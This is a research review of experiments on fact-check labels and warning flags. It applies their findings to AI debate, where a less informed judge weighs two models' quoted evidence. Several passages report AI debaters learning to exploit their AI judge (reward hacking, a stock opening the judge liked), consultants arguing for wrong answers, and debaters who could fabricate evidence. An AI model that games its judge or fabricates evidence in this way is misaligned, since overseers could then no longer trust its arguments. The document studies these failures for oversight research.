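# Do correction flags change judgments? Evidence from fact-checking research and what it implies for AI debate

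## What is a correction flag, and how would we know that it worked?

A correction flag is a short mark, such as "verified", "unverified" or "false", that reports the result of a check on a claim. A checker attaches it before someone else judges the claim. Social media companies have flagged news posts that fact-checkers rejected, and AI researchers flag the evidence that language models offer when they argue a case. Both groups hope that readers who cannot check a claim themselves will believe it less if it fails a check, and so reach better conclusions.

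Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023), a research note from the AI company Anthropic, includes a debate that illustrates correction flags. The question was whether a man in a story about time machines, Dan, took a character named Blote to a time machine factory or to a prison. Two copies of a language model could see the story, and each argued for one answer. A third model had to choose between the answers without seeing the story. The factory side quoted a directory entry for "Time, Incorporated", Dan pointing out a flat roof, and Blote exclaiming on arrival that this must be the assembly area. A program checked these quotes against the story and marked them all verified. The prison side relied on a passage in which Dan says that this is where "they do time" and their machine passes through a barred door. The program marked that passage unverified, which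 left the prison side with one verified quote, about the flight, that fitted either answer.

The correct answer was the prison. Radhakrishnan had instructed the judge to trust only verified quotes, so a judge that followed this instruction would have disregarded the best evidence for the correct answer. The note includes the judge's prompt, but not the judge's choice or the reason the quote failed to match. The check was strict, though, and marked a quote with a harmless copying error the same way as an invented one.

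### Why overseers want a checker

A checker is a person, program or model that examines claims and attaches flags. In AI debate, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge, either a person or a model, picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. The proposal assumes that lying successfully is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater with a capable opponent does best by telling the truth.

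Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, before the same judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had their consultants argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a system that knows more than its raters can learn merely to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

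In the study by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters were people, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, while model judges were right 76% and 54% of the time. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, and model judges 48%.

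Later results for model judges are more mixed. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used questions about scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85% to 90%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = .068).

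Debate does little for a judge who cannot tell whether the evidence is real. Khan and colleagues limited their conclusions to debates with verified evidence because, without verification, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right. The opponent would deny it, and the judge would have only one debater's word against the other's. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey during the project, 81% said they mostly relied on quotes.

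Training makes the need more pressing. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models that learn from an AI judge's feedback, concludes that with current methods debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Radhakrishnan saw a mild case of this before the judge began training alongside the debaters. The debaters learned a stock opening that the judge liked, in which they granted that the other answer might look correct at first glance.

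Style doesn't affect a checker that only compares text. The program that Khan and colleagues used strips punctuation and capitals from the quote and the story, then looks for an exact match. It tags each submitted quote as verified if it matches and unverified if it doesn't. Quotes that the debater never submits reach the judge as untagged claims, as does everything else the debater writes, including the reasoning around the quotes. An untagged claim is one that carries no flag, whether or not anyone checked it. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used the same two tags and told their judge model to treat anything in ordinary quotation marks as unverified too.

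### What a flag certifies

A flag may certify that a quote exists, that a statement is true, or that the statement supports the conclusion. Blote's remark about the assembly area meets only the first of these standards. The verified tag was accurate because the words are in the story, but Blote was wrong about the place. It was a prison, and the "bar-type construction" he went on to admire was presumably the bars of the cells. The factory's advocate used the verified remark as evidence for the factory, although read correctly it is evidence for the prison.

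The limits of checking quotes were clear before anyone used the tags in debates. Menick and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, built a model called GopherCite that backs each answer with a quote. They warned that a genuine quote can be cherry-picked, and that some claims need an argument for why they follow from the quote. Some claims have no suitable quote. For example, showing that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require checking the occupations of every president.

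Their suggested remedy for cherry-picking was debate, in which an opponent looks for contrary quotes. The checker catches only invented evidence, so consultancy, which has no opponent, leaves selective evidence unchallenged. When Khan and colleagues reviewed their human judges' mistakes, they found that in 74% of the mistaken consultancies the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, who had avoided quoting it. The checker would not catch this, because every quote the consultant did use could be genuine.

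Checking whether a statement is true is more ambitious than checking its wording, and it introduces errors of its own. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026), the judge could ask another model whether the source text supported a statement. Some of the wrong verdicts came after that model rejected a true statement, and others came after it confirmed a true but irrelevant one. Even a checker that made no errors would leave some room for manipulation, because an overseer can verify the right proposition and still adopt the interpretation that a debater chose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) examines this possibility.

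A fact-checker's "false" on a news post is about truth, while the tags in these AI debates are about wording. This difference matters when comparing experiments, because a reader who responds sensibly to one kind of flag may not respond sensibly to the other. The word "unverified" is also ambiguous. In everyday use it means that nobody has confirmed the claim, but in these debates it usually means that the quote was checked and failed.

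### Four outcomes, and discernment

"Did the flag work?" can mean at least four things, which experiments need to measure separately:

- Belief in the flagged claim. After seeing the unverified tag, the judge may doubt that Dan ever said the words about doing time.
- Inferences drawn from the claim. The same judge may doubt the quote and still picture a barred door when working out where the machine landed.
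- Belief in untagged claims. A flag on one sentence can make the unmarked sentences around it look more reliable, or less.
- Accuracy of the final verdict. The judge picks the factory or the prison, and is right or wrong.

A flag can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. A judge who fully obeyed the tag in Radhakrishnan's debate would believe the flagged quote much less and would probably give the wrong verdict. A flag can also discredit a side claim that the verdict doesn't depend on, which greatly reduces belief in that claim without changing the verdict.

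We should judge correction flags by their effect on discernment, the difference between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. Lower belief is not a good sign in itself, because it can mean that readers have only become more suspicious of all claims. Suppose readers give true claims an average rating of 70 out of 100 and false claims 50, so that discernment is 20. If flags lower those ratings to 50 and 30, belief in false claims drops by 20 points but discernment is still 20. If the ratings instead fall to 65 and 30, discernment rises to 35.

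General suspicion is especially useless in a debate because the judge has to compare two sides, and trusting both less by the same amount doesn't show which is right. A judge who distrusted both sides completely would ignore their arguments and be in the same position as judges who saw only the question and the answers. Of those judges, people were right 60% of the time and models 48%.

Experimenters can also ask the judge for a probability instead of a choice. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who puts 0.9 on the correct answer loses 0.15 points, one who puts 0.5 on it loses 1 point, and one who puts 0.1 on it loses 3.3. A score like this depends on how far a flag moves the judge as well as in which direction.

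### How far a flag should move belief

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the ideal answer for a claim that carries a flag. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the claim is true before the judge sees the flag, $h$ the share of false claims that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of true claims that it flags by mistake. Here a flag means a negative mark, such as "false" or "unverified". Then

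$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi f}{\pi f + (1-\pi)h}$$

Suppose a judge gives a claim a 0.6 probability of being true, and a checker flags 90% of false claims and 10% of true ones. Out of 100 such claims, 60 are true and 40 are false. The checker flags 6 of the true ones and 36 of the false ones, so 6 of the 42 flagged claims are true, and the judge's belief in a flagged claim should fall to about 0.14. If the checker instead flags 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones, it flags 28 false claims and 18 true ones, and belief should fall only to about 0.39. If it flags true and false claims equally often, belief should stay at 0.6.

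So there is no single correct response to the word "false". A judge who drops from 0.6 to 0.4 has moved about the right distance if the flag came from the weaker checker and much too little if it came from the better one. A judge who drops to 0.1 on the weaker checker's flag has moved too far. The starting point matters as well: a claim that was 90% likely to be true should fall only to 0.5 after a flag from the better checker, because at that level its rare mistakes on true claims are as common as its hits on false ones. (A claim without a flag calls for an update too, whose size depends on coverage, the share of claims that the checker examines.)

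The error rate also depends on what the judge wants to know. An exact-match program makes almost no mistakes about whether a string of words appears in a story. It is much less accurate as a test of whether Dan really took Blote through a barred door, because it flags every honest debater who miscopies a word. A judge who assumes the "unverified" tag is equally reliable for both questions will overreact to it.

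People both overreact and underreact to evidence in general. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, had 500 people start from even odds between two possibilities and then see one signal of known accuracy, at 16 different strengths. People adjusted their estimates too much when the signal was less than 60% accurate and too little when it was at least two-thirds accurate, with the switch at about 64%. They treated the weakest signals as if they were twice as strong.

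Both checkers in the example above are on the strong side of that switch. If the curve Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data also held for flags, a typical person would end at roughly 0.23 after the better checker's flag (the ideal is 0.14) and 0.41 after the weaker checker's (the ideal is 0.39). This extrapolation probably overstates how well people would use flags, because the people in the experiment knew how accurate their signal was. The judge models in the debates of Radhakrishnan, Khan and Kenton were given instructions about which quotes to trust, but no error rate.

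## How far do warning labels move belief, and which designs work best?

Facebook began to mark some news stories as "Disputed" in December 2016, and most experiments on correction flags since then have used similar labels. Participants see true and false headlines laid out like posts in a news feed and rate how accurate each one is, or how likely they would be to share it. About half of the participants, chosen at random, see warnings on false headlines, and the rest see none. The difference between the groups is the warning effect, which is how much the warnings reduce belief or sharing.

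*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) combined 21 of these experiments, with 14,133 participants. The treatment groups, who saw labels on most of the false headlines, believed false headlines 27.6% less than the control groups did and were 24.7% less willing to share them. Ten of the experiments asked about accuracy and eleven about sharing, according to *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), a summary of the research by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. All the participants lived in the United States, and each rated between 12 and 36 headlines. They came from many online survey panels, so the result doesn't depend on any one panel.

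Martel and Rand mainly wanted to know whether labels work on people who distrust the labeller. They built an eight-question measure of trust in fact-checkers and tested it on a separate group of 1,000 people. Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about news and scored higher on analytic thinking. Among the most distrustful participants, labels still reduced belief by 12.9%, about half the average effect, and sharing by 16.7%, about two-thirds of the average effect. The researchers concluded that worries about labels backfiring by strengthening the false belief are probably overstated.

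Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why a label might work on someone who distrusts its source, but their experiments can't distinguish between them. People may trust fact-checkers' skill but not their choice of what to check. Some of the distrust may be a show of party loyalty, and some people may worry that sharing a post others know to be false would hurt their reputation. Or the label may prompt readers to look again and notice for themselves that the headline is odd. If that last explanation is right, labels should work less well on falsehoods with no visible faults. A judge in an AI debate who can't see the source text often faces falsehoods of this kind.

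### What the percentages mean

We can't tell how many people a label affects from a relative reduction alone, because that also depends on how many believed the headline without the label. A 27.6% reduction would leave about 36 believers in 100 readers if 50 would otherwise have believed a false headline, and about 7 if only 10 would have.

In May 2017, Clayton, Blair and colleagues showed about 2,500 Americans nine political headlines, six of them false (*Real Solutions for Fake News?*, 2021). The false ones included claims that Donald Trump had plagiarised *Bee Movie* for his inaugural speech and that he had sent his own plane to carry 200 stranded marines. Without any warning, people rated the false headlines "somewhat accurate" or "very accurate" 29% of the time. That fell to 19% with the label "Disputed by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" and to 16% with the label "Rated false". So of every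 100 readers shown a false headline, about 13 rejected it because of the "Rated false" label, 16 still accepted it, and 71 would have rejected it anyway.

The fall from 29% to 16% is a relative drop of 45%, which looks much bigger than Martel and Rand's average. But the percentage depends heavily on how it is calculated. For the same label and the same readers, the average rating on Clayton and colleagues' scale of 1 to 4 fell from 1.96 to 1.62, which is a drop of 17%, or 35% if the lowest answer counts as zero.

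If 29% of unwarned readers believe a headline, the average label would bring that down to 21% by Martel and Rand's figures, and to 25% among the most distrustful. Distrustful readers probably start higher, though. Clayton and colleagues found that people who approved of Trump trusted fact-checkers less and were more likely to believe false stories from the 2016 election. If 40% of a distrustful group believed a headline, a 12.9% reduction would leave 35% believing it, which is still above the 29% for unwarned readers overall.

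The sharing figure needs the same care, because most people say they wouldn't share false posts even without a label. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, scored willingness to share four false posts from -4 (extremely unlikely to share any of them) to +4. People who saw no labels already averaged -3.26, so labels could lower the average by at most 0.74 points.

The fall from 29% to 16% suggests that readers underreacted to the flags, though how far they should have moved depends on the checker's error rates. Suppose a typical reader gives a headline a 0.29 probability of being true. By Bayes' rule, a flag from the better checker in the earlier example, which wrongly flags 10% of true claims, should lower that to 0.04. A flag from the weaker checker, which wrongly flags 30%, should lower it to 0.15. Readers therefore moved about as far as they should have for the weaker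 checker, but it is hard to believe that two professional fact-checkers would jointly rate 30% of true headlines false. The comparison is loose because the share of readers who accept a headline isn't the same as one reader's probability.

The labels in these experiments were always correct, with warnings only on false posts, so a participant who obeyed every label without thinking would have improved their ratings each time. The results therefore show that people move in the direction of the flag, and roughly how far, but not whether they would rely on it less if the checker made mistakes.

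### Wording and general warnings

An earlier review by Martel and Rand (*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, 2023) concluded that the size of the effect depends on how platforms implement labels and on what they label. Wording is one of the better-tested features. In the experiment by Clayton and colleagues, "Disputed" lowered the average accuracy rating of false headlines by 0.24 points and "Rated false" lowered it by 0.34. The difference is modest but statistically clear, and it makes sense because "disputed" means only that somebody disagrees.

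Weak wording may have even less effect. Clayton and colleagues found that a "Disputed" tag lowered belief by ten percentage points, but they note that it lowered belief by only 3.7 points in an earlier experiment by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They suspect their own effect was larger because their participants had just rated a series of political statements and realised that the study was about telling true from false. In *Twitter’s Disputed Tags May Be Ineffective at Reducing Belief in Fake News*, Lees, McCarter and Sarno imitated Twitter's tags from the 2020 election. The tags reduced sharing among Democrats and independents, but did not reduce belief among Democrats, Republicans or independents. With 318 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect on belief, so it is weak evidence that the true effect is zero, though it fits the view that "disputed" is a poor choice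 of word.

Platforms can also show general warnings that don't point to a particular claim. Clayton and colleagues showed some participants a message modelled on Facebook's tips for spotting false news. It lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12. Discernment therefore didn't improve and may have shrunk slightly, though the difference between the two falls could be due to chance. The "Rated false" label had no measurable effect on true headlines, so it raised discernment by about a third of a point. Showing the general message first didn't make the specific labels work better.

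Specific corrections may not always avoid this side effect. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports survey experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on three common responses to misinformation: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of the problem. The researchers found that these can make people more suspicious of true information as well as false. The result of Clayton and colleagues is still good evidence that a short label on one headline does less collateral damage than a general warning, but only for their mix of headlines. (Whether labels also make untagged claims more believable, the implied truth effect, is a separate question.)

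Some labels show where a post came from but not whether it is true. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments with such labels on posts containing AI-generated images. The labels lowered belief in the main claim that the image implied by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the second, they also lowered the credibility of the image itself by 0.34. Readers therefore doubted the image somewhat more than the claim, although the margins of error overlap, and most of the doubt carried over to the claim. That is reasonable if the image was the main evidence, but less so if someone used a generated picture to illustrate a real event.

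### Who issues the label, and whether it gives a reason

Horne tested the same kind of warning from four sources: the platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI tool. The 2,049 participants, all regular users of Facebook or Twitter, each rated eight posts, half of them false. Every warning reduced trust in the false posts. On a scale from -1 to +1, the drop was 0.14 for the AI tool, 0.12 for fact-checkers, 0.11 for other users and 0.10 for the platform. The differences between sources were small, and none remained statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons.

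The label's source mattered more to people who distrusted news organisations. Among them, the AI label lowered trust by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the fact-checkers' label and 0.20 for the label from other users. The platform's label had no significant effect on this group. People who trusted news organisations responded about equally to all four. Sceptics may have seen fact-checkers as part of the news business and the AI tool as an outsider. But Horne ran the study in May 2023, when most people had much less experience with AI than they have now, so the AI tool's advantage may not have lasted.

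Even when the warning had a good reputation, people still found more trustworthy the posts that they had found more trustworthy without labels. Participants evidently combined the label with their own impression of the content, as they should if they regard the label as informative but fallible.

Most labels give only a verdict, but Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter), has users write short explanations of what is wrong with a post. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* reports a survey experiment that compared these notes with flags without explanations. On a scale from 0 to 1, participants' average trust was 0.59 for a flag from experts, 0.57 for a flag from the community, and 0.63 for a community note with reasons. Adding reasons to a community flag therefore increased trust three times as much as changing its source to experts. The political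 gap was larger than either effect, with Joe Biden's supporters rating the notes 0.68 and Trump's supporters rating them 0.58.

These ratings measure trust in the fact-check, though, and a reader can trust a note without changing their mind about the post. The evidence for giving reasons is therefore promising but less direct than the evidence for clear wording, which comes from experiments that measured belief in the claim itself. The survey also showed people the notes and asked about them, whereas someone scrolling through a real feed may never read one. The issue has become more pressing since 2025, when Meta, Facebook's parent company, replaced outside fact-checkers in the United States with notes written by users.

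### Timing, and how long the effect lasts

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) tested whether the effect of a fact-check depends on when people see it. The 2,683 participants read 18 true and 18 false headlines and rated the accuracy of each. Depending on their group, they saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, alongside it, or just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

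Tags shown after the headline worked best. They reduced misjudged headlines a week later by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside the headline. Tags shown before the headline did little. Misjudgments rose by 6.6% in one experiment and fell by 5.7% in the other. Brashier and colleagues think a late tag works as feedback on a guess. Someone who has just committed to an answer is more likely to remember learning it was wrong, or that a hesitant answer was right.

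Most of this advantage came from the true headlines, the only ones on which late tags clearly did better. For false headlines, tags shown after reading lowered belief by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. A checker that marks only false claims, as social media companies usually do, might gain little by waiting. The procedure also helped the late tags by making everyone judge each headline first. Brashier and colleagues warn that people who scroll without judging may have no clear first impression for the feedback to correct.

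Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) found a different ordering in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*. Participants saw 15 headlines, three of them false, with a warning before, below or after each false one. The early warning covered the headline until the reader clicked to acknowledge it. It had some small advantages over the others, but on most measures it was not significantly better than a label below the headline. Differences between the two studies could explain the conflicting results. Brashier and colleagues tagged all 36 headlines, whereas Grady and colleagues warned about only three and required readers to respond, which may have made the early warning harder to ignore. Grady and colleagues also had a much smaller sample, with 418 people completing both sessions. I put more weight on Brashier and colleagues for the benefit of late tags, and treat the choice between early and simultaneous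 tags as open.

The effect fades in both studies. In the study by Grady and colleagues, participants two weeks later again believed headlines they had once known to be false, especially headlines that suited their politics, whichever warning they had seen. Every group in that study had received a warning, so we can't tell how much of the original benefit was left. Brashier and colleagues included a group that received no warning, and found that tags alongside false headlines still lowered belief by 0.08 points after a week. Clayton and colleagues, with different headlines and participants, found an immediate drop of 0.34 for "Rated false". If the two results are at all comparable, roughly three-quarters of the effect disappears within a week.

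People forget some labels almost at once. In Horne's study, participants rated just eight posts. About 90% of those who saw labels remembered at the end that there had been labels, but on average they correctly recalled only 60% of the headlines that had carried one. Forgetting is less of a problem for a judge who gives a verdict within minutes than for a voter, but a long argument with many flags could still leave the judge unsure which quote had failed.

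### Corrections inside AI-written text

A chatbot can also correct a false claim in the middle of its answer, where readers may miss the correction among the other text. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether readers notice such corrections. The researchers recruited 100 speakers each of English, German and Chinese, who rated the accuracy of five false statements on subjects such as astronomy and medicine. For each statement, participants then read a language model's reply to a student who had repeated it, and rated the statement again. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers asked them to pick useful search terms from the reply.

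Each participant saw one of four kinds of reply: an explicit refutation, indirect pushback (such as calling the statement an oversimplification), praise or confirmation followed by indirect pushback, or praise or confirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered belief. Even then, English speakers called the false statement inaccurate in only 46.7% of ratings and German speakers in 43.8%, compared with about 29% for both groups after indirect pushback.

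Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only the replies that affirmed first and then pushed back indirectly produced a significant correction. The study can't establish that a cultural preference for indirect criticism caused this difference. Each language group saw different statements, the Chinese speakers were more educated on average, and each combination of language and reply had only about 25 people. The replies were also real model outputs, so they differed in more than their tone.

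The English and German results fit the advantage of "Rated false" over "Disputed", and suggest that plain wording matters even more when a correction has no label to make it stand out. The models' replies to students and professors in general ran to about 47 lines, with only two or three lines of pushback. The test was also hard because the researchers chose statements that at least one model had failed to reject when asked directly whether they were true. But all five statements were false, so the study couldn't measure discernment, meaning it couldn't distinguish readers who had understood the correction from readers who had become suspicious of everything.

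General disclaimers on AI text warn about the system rather than a specific claim. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that they can backfire by making the AI seem honest and self-aware. In the study, 52 respondents gave 378 sets of ratings to short passages about finance, medicine and AI. The passages had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much respondents said the disclaimer had influenced them.

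That question seems to have measured something other than influence, since respondents who saw no disclaimer still rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 for a banner. The claim about honesty rests on open-ended comments, including one from a respondent who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. A direct test would compare trust in passages with and without a disclaimer. Todkar collected trust ratings for both but reports them only by subject and by whether the passage used persuasive language. High trust wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the passages gave general information and weren't designed to be false. This study gives little reason to believe that a disclaimer can raise confidence, though the idea is worth testing.

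## Do corrections ever strengthen the false belief?

Warning labels lower belief on average, even among people who distrust fact-checkers. But for much of the 2010s, researchers and journalists worried that correcting a false claim could make some people believe it more, a result psychologists call the backfire effect. If this were common, a checker should sometimes leave a false claim alone.

The worry goes back mainly to Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). In autumn 2005, they asked 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read a mock news article about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. In it, Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. For some students, chosen at random, the article also described a CIA report concluding that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons at the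 time of the invasion and no programme to make them. All the students then rated a statement that Iraq had such weapons but Saddam had hidden or destroyed them just before American troops arrived.

Among the 97 liberal and centrist students, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%. Among the 33 conservatives, agreement rose from 32% to 64%.

The correction group must have had 11 or 14 conservatives to produce those percentages, so the jump amounts to about four people. If the correction had no effect on these 33 students, chance would produce a jump at least this large about once in 12 to 15 experiments. Nyhan and Reifler's test was stronger because it used all five points of the agreement scale, and it found a clear difference between left and right (p < .01).

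In spring 2006 they ran a second round with 197 students. This time the correction about Iraqi weapons made conservatives less likely to believe the claim. But correcting Bush's claim that his tax cuts had raised government revenue increased agreement with it among 60 conservatives from 36% to 67%. A third correction, of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research, reduced belief among conservatives and centrists but made no significant difference to liberals, the group they had expected to believe it. A further experiment, on the war in Afghanistan, found nothing important. In all, corrections backfired in two of the five experiments.

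Two such results are less likely than one to be due to chance, but wording may have contributed to the first. The 2005 correction mentioned that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his chemical weapons, and the statement that students rated said he had hidden or destroyed his weapons. A conservative could therefore find some support for the statement in the correction. The 2006 version mentioned destruction in neither text, and the backfire disappeared. Nyhan and Reifler also suggest that the war had become less important to conservatives by then.

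### Worldview and familiarity

Researchers have proposed two different mechanisms for backfire. Nyhan and Reifler favoured the explanation that people defend their worldview. On this account, an unwelcome correction prompts people to think of counterarguments, which can leave them with more reasons for their belief than they had before. They argued that distrust of the media alone wouldn't explain the result, because people who distrust a source should just ignore it. Whether they attributed the 2006 articles to the *New York Times* or Fox News made no significant difference.

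The other proposed mechanism is familiarity. A correction usually repeats the false claim, and people tend to find repeated claims more believable. A reader who later forgets the correction but still recognises the claim might think it is true.

The worldview account predicts that corrections will backfire on subjects people care about, while the familiarity account predicts that they will backfire for new claims and after a delay, whatever the reader's politics. A judge in an AI debate has no stake in a question such as where Blote's time machine landed but reads many unfamiliar claims about it, so familiarity would be the bigger concern.

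For years, the main evidence for familiarity backfire was an unpublished experiment with a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. After 30 minutes, readers misremembered many of the myths as facts. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes this experiment as the only clear demonstration of the effect. The experiment still influenced advice to health workers, and *Going with the Grain of Cognition*, a 2016 article on childhood vaccination, cited it as evidence that refuting myths can backfire.

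*Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) reports an experiment with 120 participants, some of whom read ten vaccine myths with a fact beneath each. A week later, this group believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines cause autism and other side effects, and was less willing to vaccinate.

### Attempts to replicate backfire

*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) was the largest test of the worldview account. Its five experiments tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people, using polarised subjects on which backfire seemed most likely. None of the corrections backfired. Earlier in the project, after covering 36 issues, Wood and Porter had seen backfire on one, again Iraqi weapons, but they told Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, that simpler phrasing changed that result. People did accept a correction more readily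 when it contradicted the other party.

A second result from Nyhan and Reifler (2015) comes from a national survey experiment that corrected the myth that the flu vaccine can give people the flu. GBH (2014), a Boston public broadcaster, reported that the correction reduced belief in the myth but backfired on intentions, making people who worried about side effects less likely to say they would get vaccinated. Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, repeated the experiment as part of a larger study of flu vaccines and found no backfire.

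Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment by Pluviano and colleagues with 380 adults in the United Kingdom. Four groups saw either myths paired with facts, the same myths simply labelled as myths, diagrams of the risks, or photographs of sick children, and a fifth group served as a control. Participants answered seven questions on each of three outcomes (side effects, autism and willingness to vaccinate), immediately and a week later.

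No group ended up with stronger false beliefs than the control group at either time. This was also true of the third of participants who were most hostile to vaccines and cared most about the subject. Pairing myths with facts reduced both false beliefs immediately. The researchers suggest that Pluviano and colleagues may have got a false positive because their sample was small, or that their Italian participants were unusually sceptical of vaccines in 2016.

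The group that saw only labelled myths comes closest to testing correction flags. Familiarity backfire should have been strongest there, because participants read ten false claims and no explanations that might help them remember the correction. Their belief in the claims didn't rise relative to the control group, but it didn't clearly fall either. After a week their belief scores were somewhat lower, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Ecker and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small effects.

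Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, looked for backfire around the 2024 Paris Olympics. Shortly before the Games, participants in the United States, France and South Africa rated three false claims and then saw a fact-check of each. Three weeks later, 606 of them rated the same claims alongside three new false ones. They rated the old claims about as inaccurate as the new ones, with averages of 3.86 and 3.79 on a scale where 6 means very inaccurate.

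The small difference is in the direction of a successful correction, and the margin of error rules out all but a tiny backfire on average. But most of whatever benefit the fact-checks of false claims had at first seems to have gone. By contrast, participants rated true claims as much more accurate if they had earlier seen a fact-check confirm them. The fact-checks had one small unwanted effect: they raised people's estimates of how many fellow citizens would believe the false claims from about 54% to 56%.

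### How noise can look like backfire

Suppose 100 people all believe a false claim to the same degree, 4 out of 10, but the question is so vague that each answer is randomly either 2 points too high or 2 points too low. About 50 people answer 2 and 50 answer 6. A correction then lowers everyone's belief to 3, so the second answers are either 1 or 5. Of those who first answered 2, about 25 now answer 5. The correction appears to have backfired for a quarter of the participants, although it lowered everyone's belief.

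An analyst who looked only at the initial doubters would see their average rise from 2 to 3. This is regression to the mean. People with extreme first answers tend to give less extreme second answers because their first answers were extreme partly by chance. If the random error were half a point or less, nobody's answer would rise. A control group would reveal the problem, since about 25 in 100 people would give higher answers the second time without any correction.

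*The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in two experiments with 388 and 532 people. Participants rated their belief in 21 false claims, on subjects from the gender pay gap to the ingredients of Marmite, and rated them again three weeks later. About half the participants saw a correction after first rating each claim. The researchers counted any rise in belief of at least 2 points on an 11-point scale as an apparent backfire.

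In the first experiment, belief in the average claim rose in 12.7% of the people who saw corrections and 24.0% of those who didn't, so corrections roughly halved the share of people whose belief rose. The second experiment had the same pattern. Neither experiment had a claim for which belief rose significantly more often with corrections than without them.

Apparent backfire was most common for claims on which the control group gave inconsistent answers. A claim's reliability (how well first answers predicted second ones) correlated with its backfire rate at -0.61 in one experiment and -0.73 in the other. Claims that people considered important or strongly believed at first were no more likely to backfire, and in the second experiment the strongly believed claims backfired less often. Regression to the mean predicts this pattern, while the worldview account predicts the opposite.

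Corrections of unfamiliar claims backfired more often, as the familiarity account predicts. But people also answered questions about those claims less consistently, and 21 claims are too few to separate the two explanations well. People may answer inconsistently because they have no settled view on, for example, whether Marmite contains meat, rather than because the question was bad.

Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's original result, because they measured belief only once and compared students who had seen the correction with students who hadn't. But noise can still matter, because a single question about a complicated statement gives erratic answers, which can produce a large accidental gap between the two conditions when a subgroup is small. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that every reported worldview backfire came from a subgroup, and that the kind of subgroup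 varied between studies. An earlier review by three of them found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, although these made up only half of the measures they examined.

### Why false beliefs last anyway

Nyhan himself now thinks that backfire is extremely rare. He and Reifler later ran an experiment with Wood and Porter that corrected a claim by Donald Trump about crime. The correction reduced the false belief among supporters of both presidential candidates. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) writes that people read far more into the 2010 results than the experiments supported.

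He argues that false beliefs last because corrections wear off, often fail to reach the people who need them, and compete with politicians and media outlets that keep repeating the false claims. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately, but by 2012 it had returned to its earlier level. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check.

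Repetition is the most likely of these causes to matter in an AI debate, because a debater can restate a flagged claim in every round.

### What the null results leave open

A few people's belief can rise after a correction even when the average does not. In the experiment by Ecker and colleagues, belief had risen after a week in 10% of the control group and in 12% to 18% of the other four groups. With about 75 people per group, those differences could easily be due to chance, but they could also reflect a small minority who reacted badly. To find such people, researchers would need to measure each person's belief several times before and after a correction.

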